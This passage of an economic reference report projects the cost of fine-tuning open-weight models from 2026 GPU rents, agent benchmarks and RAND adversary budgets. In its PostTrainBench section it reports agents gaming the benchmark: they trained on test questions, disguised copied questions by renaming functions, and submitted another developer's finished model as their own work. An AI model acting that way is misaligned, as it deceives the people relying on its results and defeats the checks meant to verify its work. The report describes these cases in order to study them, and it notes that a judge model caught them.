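| March 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | One-year contracts | $2.40 |
| 25 May 2026 | Ornn's price series, at its peak | $2.94 |
| 16 October 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 |
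| Early November 2026 | Posted on-demand prices, median | $3.92 |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied rental price | $2.95 |

The May peak and the 3% to 9% drop in price that followed are from LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). The last reading is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Rents rose by about 5% if the table's $2.74 is compared with the on-demand price of October 2025, whose midpoint was $2.60. That is a closer match than the table's $1.70, which would imply a rise of more than 60% in a year. The $1.70 is for a customer who signs for a year and typically pays a quarter of the money in advance, while the $2.74 is for completed rentals of cloud capacity, whatever their length.

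On-demand customers, including small teams, had trouble finding machines in early 2026, though listed prices stayed close to the previous year's. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so when demand grows they run out of machines before they raise prices. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which mixes contract, on-demand and other prices, was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, but its on-demand column is marked "Sold Out" for February, March and April. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none.

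### Why rents rose

Demand for chips grew faster than the new supply. Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected H100 rents to drop as the much more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the growth in demand to open-weight models, image and video generators, and above all AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running commands and reading the results. Agents use far more tokens than a person chatting with a model.

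Expensive memory also limited the supply of chips to rent. In early 2026, the prices of two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped projects that no longer looked profitable. The largest AI developers renewed their leases on old H100s, in some cases until 2028, instead of returning them. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

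### Which price a small buyer pays

When CF Benchmarks (2026) set up an H100 rental index in July, it noted that no single transparent reference price was widely established. The price readings for October and November differ by more than rents changed all year. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks prices that 75 providers post publicly. The median for an on-demand H100 was $3.92 an hour in early November, but on the marketplace Lium it was $1.79. The worked example's 133-hour run would cost about $240 on Lium, $365 at the completed-rental price and $520 at the posted median.

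A team that needs one machine for a weekend pays the posted price, which depends mostly on how much the team shops around. The index of completed rentals that EconoTimes quotes gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so it probably understates what a one-off customer pays. Customers who let the provider take the machine back at short notice pay less. Sarı finds a typical discount of 46% for the group of chips that includes the H100, which would bring $3.92 down to about $2.10. Interruptions do little harm to fine-tuning if the software saves its progress regularly.

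Big customers get better terms because they commit for years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of computing capacity. CoreWeave, a large chip-rental company, got about $40 million on deals of three to six months. Other providers got $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts, or a quarter to just under half as much. The deals involve different chips and dates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the size of the discount, but longer commitments clearly get lower prices.

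Despite the shortage, Sarı's median rental price for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. Over the same period, the median for the group with the H100 and A100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Part of the newest group's increase probably comes from the expensive B200 and B300 joining the listings. The older chips are still poor value for training. A V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2017, rents for $0.99 an hour and has about an eighth of an H100's peak speed, so it costs twice as much per operation as an H100, even at the H100's posted median price.

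The indexes disagree on which chip is cheapest to train on. Blackwell chips are worth up to 2.5 times the H100's rent, based on the Llama 2 fine-tuning test. A B200 costs 2.0 times as much as an H100 by Sarı's posted medians, which makes it the better buy, but 3.2 times as much by EconoTimes' implied prices, which makes the H100 cheaper for training.

Renting a gaming card is another way to avoid the shortage. Sarı lists a rented RTX 5090 at $0.72 an hour. At that price, the worked example's eighteen-day QLoRA run would cost about $320. The same job on H100s costs about $350 at the posted median, so the gaming card saves little, but it is more often in stock.

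### Checking the trend against rents

Purchase-price data gave a gain in performance per dollar of 49% a year. What did renters get? Suppose a team rented an A100, the H100's predecessor, for $2 an hour in late 2023. (The $2 is a round assumption and not an index reading.) The A100's peak 16-bit speed is 312 trillion operations per second, and the H100's is 989 trillion. Dividing speed by hourly rent gives

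A100 in late 2023: 312 ÷ $2.00 = 156

H100 in October 2026: 989 ÷ $2.74 = 361

The team gets 2.3 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar after a little under three years, which is growth by a factor of about 1.3 a year. That yearly factor would be 1.2 if the A100 had cost $1.50, and 1.45 if it had cost $2.50.

| Comparison | Starting rent | Later rent | Gain per dollar | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
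| A100, then H100 (completed rentals) | $2.00, late 2023 | $2.74, October 2026 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| A100, then H100 (posted prices) | $2.00, late 2023 | $3.92, November 2026 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| A100 throughout | $2.00, late 2023 | $1.94, November 2026 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H100 throughout, one-year contracts | $2.98, late 2023 | $2.40, April 2026 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| H100 throughout, composite index | $6.62, late 2023 | $2.80, March 2026 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

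Every row is below the 49%. The A100's price hardly fell, so the whole gain in the first two rows comes from changing chips. Much of that gain was already available in late 2023 to teams that could commit to a year, since an H100 on a one-year contract gave 2.1 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the $2 A100. The composite index fell the most because it started so high. It gives extra weight to the largest cloud companies, and customers who paid those companies' 2023 prices could save a lot.

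For a small renter, a 1.3-fold fall in the price of a FLOP each year seems a fair central estimate, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5. At the central rate, the price would fall by a factor of 2.2 over three years and 3.7 over five.

### How long the shortage may last

In its article on the spring price rise, SemiAnalysis thought rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. It named three things to watch: how much capacity the new GB300 machines add, whether shortages in chip and memory manufacturing get worse, and how fast AI developers' revenue grows. The server price rises due in early 2027 show that the memory shortage has not ended.

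By late November there were signs that rental prices were starting to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks. EconoTimes' readings for the week to 28 November only partly support this. The B300's rental price fell by 5.7%, but the B200's rose by 4.7%, the H100's by 2.1% and the H200's by 14.7%. If there is a glut, it seems to have started with the newest chips, and it may take some time to reach the older ones that small teams rent.

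The rent on the best-paid five-year contract is about 47% of the rent on short contracts. A rent that started at the short-contract level and fell steadily by 30% a year would average about the same over five years. Providers and customers may therefore expect rents to fall at least that fast. Providers may also accept less in return for guaranteed income, which helps them borrow. Both explanations are probably true, but the contracts alone can't show how much of the discount each accounts for.

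A shortage that ended in 2027 could easily cancel most of the expected saving in the first year or two, but it would barely affect the cost of fine-tuning in year five.

### Tests of agents that fine-tune models

AI agents, which helped drive up chip rents, can also do some of the work that a team would otherwise pay a person to do. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much. Each agent got a small base model that had been through initial training only, one H100, an internet connection and ten hours to raise the model's score on one named test. The agent had to find or write its own code and training data, with no advice on method.

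There were 28 tasks, each pairing one of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with one of seven tests. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model. Another AI model checked each run for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The agent measured a starting score of zero, found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. Nearly six hours later, the job hit a time limit with 38% of the training done. The agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples, finished training, found a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and trained once more on 30,000 examples. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the final model scored 37.3%.

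Across all 28 tasks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their own developers had fine-tuned. The agent's gain is less impressive than it looks, because untrained models often give the right answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed them a few solved examples, without any training, the models' average rose to 18.1%.

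Scores have risen quickly since. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) lists scores for newer agents fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. The best general-purpose agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 36.5%, compared with 4.5% for the base model without fine-tuning and 44.8% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

| Test | Best agent, March (four models) | Developers' versions | Best agent, November (Qwen3-4B) | Alibaba's version |
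|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 75.9% | 85.0% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 41.0% | 87.0% | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Writing Python functions | 24.7% | 71.5% | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Hard science questions | 25.5% | 36.2% | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| Health advice | 18.8% | 43.3% | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 5.0% | 29.2% | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 7.8% | 70.2% | 13.6% | 49.2% |
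| Weighted average | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36.5% | 44.8% |

In March the best agent closed 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions, and by November the best agent closed 79%. The November figure covers only one base model, so it may overstate the progress, but the newest agents may also do better than any in the table. Agents are strongest at function calling, which requires a model to write a correct command for another program. The format is strict, scoring is automatic, and a few thousand good examples help a lot. Agents remain far behind in creative writing.

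The comparison isn't quite fair to the developers, who used thousands of GPU-hours to make a model that is good at many things. An agent that trains for one test can let the model get worse at everything else. But a buyer who wants to improve one model in one way is in the same position as the agent.

Researchers are trying to make agents better at fine-tuning in two ways. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that organise the agent's work, for example by recording every dataset it has tried or by setting separate steps for planning, training and testing. RSI-Dojo instead produces large numbers of practice tasks, so that a model can learn fine-tuning the way it learned programming.

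### What an agent adds to the bill

Renting an H100 for ten hours cost $27 at the October price. The agent's tokens can cost about as much again, or only about a dollar. Opus 4.6's tokens cost $600 to $750, apparently for all 28 tasks, which would be $21 to $27 per task. GPT-5.2's tokens cost under $35 for the set, or under $1.25 per task. GPT-5.2 scored 21.4%, which differs from Opus 4.6's score by no more than the variation between runs.

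A complete attempt by the more expensive agent therefore costs about $50. At the worked example's staff cost of $4,000 a week, or $100 an hour, that would buy half an hour of human work. The agent's fee depends mainly on how many decisions it makes, and fine-tuning a larger model doesn't necessarily require more decisions.

Failed runs cost more with larger models. If an agent's first attempt at the 32-billion-parameter worked example stopped at 38%, as the Gemma run did, it would waste about $140 of computing. Even if the agent itself costs almost nothing, its repeated attempts can use a lot of chip time, and chips became scarcer in 2026.

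Paying for more agent time doesn't reliably help either. Agents averaged 10% to 12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed twenty hours, many agents stopped working before the tenth hour.

### Which parts of the work get cheaper

Writing the training code, finding public data, fixing software errors and adjusting settings used to take up most of the week on a routine job, and now cost very little. PostTrainBench supplied the clear goal, automatic test and working machine that the agents also needed. But someone who wants a model to write better notes for a clinic has to decide what a better note is, collect examples that aren't on the web and build a test that measures the difference. Agents can help with all of this, but PostTrainBench doesn't measure how well.

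The agents also all relied on supervised fine-tuning and mostly avoided more powerful methods. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. Rank and colleagues think agents will probably need reinforcement learning, distillation from stronger models or a new method to match the developers' versions.

Those methods are harder to get right. *On-Policy Distillation Adventures* records one researcher's attempt to follow a published recipe with a 4-billion-parameter student. The student's scores collapsed after about 120 steps. The program that generated text and the program that trained the model gave slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights, and the errors built up. A lower learning rate kept training stable but slow. Limiting the influence of the mismatched tokens worked at first, then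 failed near the end. Ignoring those tokens solved the problem. The researcher then tested 17 alternative values across eight settings. The findings included that longer answers helped and larger teachers mostly didn't.

An agent could run all 17 tests overnight. Working out why the scores collapsed is closer to research, and a skilled person still saves the most money there. But the researcher published the fix, so later teams and agents can apply it without understanding the cause.

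Someone also has to check whether the improvement is real. The judge flagged Opus 4.6 for using test questions 12 times in 84 runs. In one case the agent had renamed the functions in copied questions, which hid their source. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version, but it trained three of the four base models on questions from that test, so the 89% may be inflated. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 21.6% without being flagged, so a good score didn't require cheating. A buyer can protect against most of this by testing the model on questions the agent never sees, but a person has to write those questions or at least withhold them from the agent.

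Suppose a person spends one day on the goal, the hidden test and the final check, while an agent runs ten small trials at $50 each and wastes one full-size run.

| | Without an agent | With an agent | With an agent and one hour of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | | $800 | $100 |
| Ten trial attempts | | $500 | $500 |
| One failed full run | | $365 | $365 |
| Staff time and failed runs | $4,000 | $1,665 | $965 |

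The middle column is a guess about a routine job in late 2026, and a team attempting reinforcement learning would save less. As with LoRA, the drop from $4,000 to $1,665 belongs in the starting cost, S, and only later improvement counts towards the yearly multiplier for agents. If agents took three years to cut the human part from a day to an hour, the cost would fall from $1,665 to $965, which is a yearly multiplier of about 0.83 at constant rents. A range of 0.6 to 1.0 is reasonable. Reaching 0.6 would require agents to master reinforcement learning and waste fewer runs, while the multiplier would be 1.0 if agents couldn't take over any of the remaining human work.

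## 2027 to 2031: a projection with numbers

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights in December 2026, and a team could buy a particular improvement to it that day. The scenarios below estimate what that improvement would cost in December 2029 and December 2031. They are calculations made for this reference from the rates in earlier sections, not a published forecast. All amounts are in 2026 dollars.

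### Computing

The computing cost falls when a dollar buys more arithmetic and when the improvement needs less of it, so the two yearly gains multiply:

cost after t years = cost at release ÷ (chip gain × software gain)ᵗ

| Scenario | Computing per dollar, gain per year | Software, gain per year | Combined | Fall in 3 years | Fall in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.4 times | 7.6 times |
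| Middle | 1.35 | 2 | 2.7 | 20 times | 143 times |
| Fast | 1.49 | 3 | 4.47 | 89 times | 1,785 times |

The slow rate for computing per dollar is what renters of the same A100s got from late 2023 to November 2026, when the rent hardly changed (from "2026: rented chips cost more, and AI agents do more of the work"). The fast rate is Epoch AI's trend for purchased chips (from "2006 to 2025: how fast chips became cheaper per operation"). It is adjusted for inflation; in current dollars it is 45% a year. None of the rental comparisons for 2023 to 2026 reached the fast rate, so the fast scenario assumes that renters will do better than they have so far. The middle rate is slightly above the 1.3 that a small renter probably got. Over five years the difference lowers the rent by about 17%, a modest allowance for the end of the 2026 shortage.

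The software rates come from "2024 to 2026: how fast software reduces the computing needed". The slow rate of 1.5 is about what better data and faster code contribute without any new training method. The rate of 2 is higher than that section's central estimate of 1.7, to allow for new methods that together cut the computing by a little more than half over five years. The fast rate of 3 matches Anthropic's informal figure for the training that developers do before release, so using it means assuming that an old model benefits as much as a new one.

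With the earlier central estimates of 1.3 and 1.7, the cost would fall about 53-fold in five years instead of 143-fold. The middle scenario is therefore somewhat fast.

The true figure could also lie outside the table. If rents stay flat and software improves by a factor of only 1.1 a year, the bottom of the earlier range, the cost falls by 38% in five years. The fall in the fast scenario is larger than the thousandfold fall that Scharre projected for training new models, which is hard to believe for fine-tuning an old model unless an unusually good method appears.

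At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour, $60,000 buys about 21,900 H100-hours. After five years in the middle scenario, the same improvement takes about 680 H100-hours, and an hour's worth of H100 computing costs 61 cents, for a total of about $418. In the fast scenario, it takes 90 hours at 37 cents each, or $34.

### Teacher output

The three rates for teacher output, 1.7, 5 and 10 times a year, come from the price study by Gundlach and colleagues (see "2025 to 2026: cheaper teacher models and better ways to learn from them"). The first is for the lowest band of science scores, and the other two are the ends of their summary range. They also cite an earlier study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, so the rate varies even within one subject.

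A cost decline of 5 times a year is faster than the earlier central estimate of 3, which left out the gain from cheaper chips. Multiplying that estimate by the middle scenario's 1.35 for chips gives about 4. For teacher output that costs $20,000 today, the difference between 4 and 5 is only about $13 after five years, too little to matter here.

At the two faster rates of decline, the projected token price eventually falls below the cost of running a useful teacher. At the August 2026 index price, $20,000 buys about 20.6 billion tokens. Five years later, the same number of tokens would cost $6 at the middle rate and 20 cents at the fast one. Generating them with a model that uses 10 billion parameters per token would still cost about $175 at the middle scenario's 2031 price for computing.

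A team can already get part of the saving by running an open-weight model on rented chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) puts the cost of doing so at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. At that rate, the 20.6 billion tokens would cost about $2,500 to $7,200 instead of $20,000. But those figures are for chips that are busy all the time, which a small team rarely manages. A team that does manage it starts from a lower price, and its costs then follow chip rents much more closely.

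### A $100,000 project

The table applies the middle scenario to a project that costs $100,000 at release: $60,000 for computing, $20,000 for teacher output, and $20,000 for staff time including failed runs. At the $4,000 a week used earlier, the staff time is five weeks of skilled work.

| Part of the bill | At release | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $60,000 | $3,048 | $418 |
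| Teacher output | $20,000 | $160 | $6 |
| Staff time, if it gets no cheaper | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $23,208 | $20,424 |
| Total, if staff time halves in cost each year | $100,000 | $5,708 | $1,050 |

If staff time gets no cheaper, the project reaches 96% of its maximum possible saving by the third year, and the next two years cut the cost by less than $3,000. After five years, staff time makes up 98% of the cost.

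The part of the cost that falls slowest eventually makes up most of the total. This limits savings in the same way that Amdahl's law limits how much a program can speed up when one part of it never gets faster. Here staff time is a fifth of the starting cost, so unless it falls too, the total can fall at most fivefold, however cheap computing becomes. If staff time were a twentieth of the cost, the limit would be twentyfold. In the worked example at the start, where staff time was three-quarters of the cost, the limit is only 1.3-fold.

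Halving the cost of staff each year removes this limit, but it requires a lot from AI agents. In the earlier $1,665 example of a routine job, cutting the human work from a day to an hour over three years halves the cost of that work each year, but lowers the total by only 17% a year if computing prices stay constant. In the middle scenario, the $865 for trial attempts and a failed run would also fall, to about $44, and the total would then fall by slightly more than half each year.

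Five halvings would cut five weeks of work to about six hours. That is conceivable for a job with a clear goal and an automatic test, but much harder to picture for less routine work.

On the other hand, $20,424 is probably too high even if human work never gets cheaper, because some of the $20,000 pays for failed runs. If failed runs account for a quarter of the $20,000, and their cost falls at the same rate as the cost of computing, the five-year total is about $15,500.

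| Total after 5 years | Staff cost constant | Staff cost falls 17% a year | Staff cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $29,300 | $17,200 | $9,900 |
| Middle | $20,400 | $8,300 | $1,050 |
| Fast | $20,000 | $7,900 | $660 |

Moving from the middle to the fast scenario makes computing twelve times cheaper but saves only about $400 in every column, because computing already costs very little in the middle scenario.

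Once staff time is cheap, testing may well become the bottleneck. A better training method doesn't make it cheaper to run a fixed model through a fixed test. If the tests cost $1,000 at release, they would still cost about $220 after five years of the middle scenario's chip gains, which is more than half of that scenario's entire computing bill. Gundlach and colleagues found that one software-repair test already cost thousands of dollars to run on some models.

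### Rising rents

Suppose chip rents rise by 10% a year until 2031 and newer chips don't offset the increase. One such year is plausible after the increases of 2026, but five in a row would be unlikely. If software still halves the computing needed each year, the $60,000 cost falls to about $3,000 after five years instead of $418. Teacher output, which also requires chips, would cost about $130.

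The total is $23,200 with constant staff costs, compared with $20,400 in the middle scenario. With halving staff costs, it is $3,800, compared with $1,050. The second difference is more worrying for a forecaster, because the price is more than three times as high.

Data-centre construction is one reason to doubt such a long rise. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts in an advanced stage of construction on just 40 sites, all due in 2027. They expect well over 40 gigawatts in total that year, while an investor they argue with expects about 25. But they also warn that the shortage could move to the chips that go inside, so new buildings don't guarantee cheap computing.

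Construction costs also suggest that rents have room to fall. According to Cape Fear Advisors, building a megawatt of computing capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year, spread over five years. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt, and three-year contracts bring in over $20 million. Short-term prices could drop by 70% to 80% and still cover construction, but not electricity and interest as well. These prices are for large customers, so a small team renting one machine may see the drop later.

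Forecasters may soon have better estimates of future chip rents. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a forward curve from Silicon Data that estimates the price of locking in chips for a given term, and the future prices this implies. If a one-year contract costs $2.40 an hour and a two-year contract costs $2.00, the second year must cost $1.60 on average, ignoring interest, since (2.40 + 1.60) ÷ 2 = 2.00. Such implied prices could replace the assumed chip gain for the first few years, although they also include whatever customers pay for certainty.

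### One large gain instead of a steady rate

Software progress on an old model may well come as one good method followed by very little. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on hard science and mathematics tests. Suppose one method with a gain of that size appears between 2027 and 2031, and software brings no other savings.

| Computing cost of the project | After 3 years | After 5 years |
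|---|---|---|
| Steady gain of 2 times a year | $3,000 | $418 |
| Tenfold gain, already here | $2,400 | $1,300 |
| Tenfold gain, not yet here | $24,400 | $13,400 |

The projected cost three years after release differs tenfold depending on when one discovery is made. Assuming a steady rate of decline gives a figure close to the favourable case, so someone who relied on it could be badly wrong if the unfavourable case occurred. The same discovery also averages out to a 2.15-fold fall in cost per year when measured over three years, but only 1.6-fold when measured over five.

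The price of running models has dropped suddenly like this before. In data from Gundlach and colleagues, a model that cost 10 cents to run through a competition mathematics test matched a score that had cost a dollar about three months earlier. If that rate continued for a year, the price would fall ten-thousandfold, which is implausible.

### A halt in published research

Most small teams use methods that other people have published. Scharre expected capabilities to spread more slowly if new algorithms became less widely available. In one scenario, everyone stops publishing methods and new open-weight models in December 2026.

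Existing methods still work, so the cost doesn't rise, but only cheaper chips bring it down. The cost of computing falls from $60,000 to $13,400 after five years. If cheaper chips are also the only thing that lowers the cost of teacher output, it falls from $20,000 to about $4,500. The total is then $37,800 if staff costs stay constant and $18,500 if they halve every year.

A halt would mainly cause delay. A team that can pay only a tenth of the release-day computing cost waits 2.3 years in the middle scenario, but 7.7 years if only chips improve. For the opposite case, Scharre found that developers cut off from new chips would trail the frontier by only two to three years, but that finding also depended on public algorithms.

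This test is deliberately harsh. A company that keeps a method secret can still sell its results, for example through a paid teacher model, an agent or a fine-tuning service that accepts old models. University researchers would presumably keep publishing. If publication stopped two years after release instead of immediately, software would already have cut the computing needed to a quarter, and that computing would cost about $3,300 in year five.

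### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest at the middle scenario, with staff costs falling by 17% a year. Before any change, the five-year total is $8,300.

| Assumption changed | Slow value | Total after 5 years | Fast value | Total after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in staff costs | none | $20,400 | halves | $1,050 |
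| Computing per dollar | 1.0 | $9,800 | 1.49 | $8,100 |
| Software | 1.5 | $9,600 | 3 | $7,900 |
| Teacher output | 1.7 | $9,700 | 10 | $8,300 |

The rate at which staff time falls affects the cost of the whole project far more than everything else combined. It also has the least evidence behind it, since tests of agents that fine-tune models only began in 2026 and cover small models and short jobs.

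Software has the largest effect on the computing bill. After five years, the bill is $1,760 at the slow software rate and $55 at the fast one, a 32-fold difference. It is $1,875 at the slow chip rate and $255 at the fast one, a difference of about seven times. So the total cost for a team that pays staff depends most on how good agents become, while the cost for someone who works for nothing depends most on new training methods.

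### Why five years is so much harder than three

An error in the starting price changes every later figure by the same factor. If the project actually costs $200,000 at release, they all double. Errors in a yearly rate compound, so a rate that is 20% too high makes the projected fall 1.7 times too large after three years and 2.5 times after five. The earlier range for software, 1.1 to 4 times a year, allows a 48-fold difference in cost after three years and a 636-fold difference after five.

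If each year's gain missed the average by a factor of 1.5, up or down at random, good and bad years would partly cancel out, and the typical error after five years would be a factor of about 2.5. If the average itself were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the error would compound to a factor of 7.6. Most of the uncertainty about software is about the average, because nobody has measured it for a fixed model.

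Estimates of software progress contain a further step that magnifies errors. Ho and colleagues, in their 2025 study of benchmarks, treat a model's ability as

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the software, which rises each year. They estimate that b adds around 0.3 units of ability a year, within a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Dividing by k and undoing the logarithm converts this into computing saved. If 0.3 units corresponds to their sixfold yearly saving and k stays fixed, 0.1 units cuts the computing needed by a factor of only 1.8 a year, and 0.5 units cuts it by a factor of about 20. The fivefold range in yearly ability gained therefore becomes an elevenfold range in the yearly rate of saving, and compounding over five years widens it further.

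The same equation helps explain why rates for new models may overstate the fall in cost for a model that has already been released. Each new model is built with the latest b, while a released one keeps most of its original b. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, which does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same training compute. This implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year, but gpt-oss-20b is a new network trained on new data, so the comparison doesn't show how much cheaper it became to improve a model built in 2020.

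Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the algorithmic innovations they tested helped equally at every scale, and that these together saved less than a factor of 10. Over the eleven years they covered, that is under 1.25 times a year. The rest of the gain depended on ever larger training runs, so they suggest that progress has helped large developers more than small ones. Better data adds to this, so 1.5 times a year is still a reasonable slow rate, but a team with a small budget and an old model is among those that gain least from the progress behind the headline figures.

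Software improvement may also slow as a model ages and researchers move on to newer ones. Suppose software improves by a factor of 2 a year for the first two years and 1.1 a year for the next three. The average over the five years is 1.4, slightly below the slow rate. Because the first two years match the middle scenario, a forecaster checking the projection in 2028 would find no error. With the middle scenario's chip gain, the project's computing would cost about $2,500 in December 2031, six times the $418 in the table.

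## When each class of actor can afford it

A lower price lets new people improve a model only once it falls below what they can spend. To work out when that happens, we need a set of budgets, and security researchers have already drawn one up. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, sorts the people who might steal a company's model into five classes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of training methods.

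| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | one, with limited professional experience | several days | $1,000 |
| Lone professional | one, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 |
| Organised group | ten experienced professionals | several months | $1 million |
| Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 specialists | a year | $10 million |
| Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 specialists | years | $1 billion |

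RAND wrote these definitions for theft, so only the money, people and time apply to fine-tuning. Someone who can break into a network doesn't necessarily know how to train a model. The budgets also fit people with ordinary aims, since a hobbyist may have about as much to spend as the amateur, and a well-funded start-up about as much as the organised group.

Each budget is for one operation and leaves out what the group already owns. RAND points out that a state with standing infrastructure pays much less for one more attack than the attack's full cost. A university with its own chips has a similar advantage in fine-tuning. RAND also describes the classes as thresholds on a continuum. The organised group's budget is a hundred times the lone professional's, and many small companies and research teams fall between the two, so the calculations below add a budget of $100,000.

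### How long each budget has to wait

If an improvement costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, it costs C ÷ fᵗ after t years. A buyer with budget B can afford it when that amount equals B, which gives

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an improvement that costs $1 million when the model comes out in December 2026. This is roughly the scale of Nvidia's work on Llama 3.1 405B, where two of the training stages would cost about $824,000 at October 2026 rents. RAND's three larger classes can pay on the first day. The table gives the wait for everyone else at the computing rates of the slow, middle and fast scenarios (1.5, 2.7 and 4.47 times a year).

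| Budget | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |
| $10,000 | 11.4 years | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |
| $1,000 | 17 years | 7 years | 4.6 years |

In the middle scenario, a small company could afford the improvement in spring 2029 and a lone professional in mid-2031. Waits of more than five years extend beyond the projection, so they mean little more than that the actor could not afford the improvement by 2031.

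The wait depends much more on how fast the cost falls each year than on the starting price. Every wait in the slow column is 3.7 times as long as in the fast one. If the improvement actually costs $2 million, the wait grows by only 0.7 years in the middle scenario and 1.7 years in the slow one.

The formula also assumes that the total cost falls as fast as the cost of computing, which probably overstates the decline. Suppose a fifth of the $1 million goes to staff time, as in the earlier $100,000 project. The next table keeps the middle scenario for computing and teacher output and changes only the staff costs.

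| Staff costs | $100,000 budget | $10,000 budget | $1,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall at the computing rate, like the rest of the bill | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 7 years |
| Not counted, because the buyer does the work | 1.9 years | 4.1 years | 6.4 years |
| Halve each year | 2.4 years | 5.1 years | 8 years |
| Fall 17% a year | 4.2 years | 16 years | 28 years |
| Stay constant | never | never | never |

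If staff costs stay constant, the total cost never drops below $200,000. The simple formula therefore works well for people who don't count their own time, and for everyone if AI agents improve quickly. It greatly underestimates the cost for a small company that pays wages while agents improve slowly.

Actors who do the work themselves without pay still have limited time. At $4,000 a week, $200,000 is equivalent to 50 weeks of skilled work, but RAND's lone professional has only several weeks. If that means four, the work has to shrink by a factor of about 12. This takes 3.6 years if agents halve the work each year, slightly less than the 4.1 years before the computing and teacher output fit the budget. If the work shrinks by 17% a year, it takes almost 14 years, and time becomes by far the tighter limit. However, RAND's time limits describe a single theft, and a determined hobbyist may work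 on a project every evening for a year.

### One buyer can pay for everyone

The waits for small budgets are based on each buyer paying for a separate training run. Tse and colleagues divide the possible users of an open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users who run what others provide, skilled developers with one machine and tools such as LoRA, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the model developer's own team. They stress that the tiers interact, because a strong team can modify a model once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

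Once someone publishes a fine-tuned version, everyone else can use it, so nobody has to wait longer than the first buyer who is willing to share. If a group with $100,000 publishes its version in spring 2029, the person with $1,000 waits 2.3 years instead of 7 and pays almost nothing. A group with $1 million could publish on the first day. Sharing is normal for harmless improvements, and Nvidia and Nous Research both released their versions of Llama. A newer free model can also shorten the wait. The long waits apply mainly to improvements that their owners keep private to make money or avoid attention.

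Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models mainly raise the risk from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing and skill. That is a fair description at release, but at the middle scenario's rates, actors with fewer resources could afford the computing for an improvement that costs $1 million at release within about two to five years.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

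*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before its release to see how dangerous a rich and capable adversary could make it. The tests covered biology and computer security, where misuse could do severe harm.

Their imagined adversary had technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget, such as seven figures in dollars, but could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which probably made its adversary more skilled than most real adversaries with the same budget.

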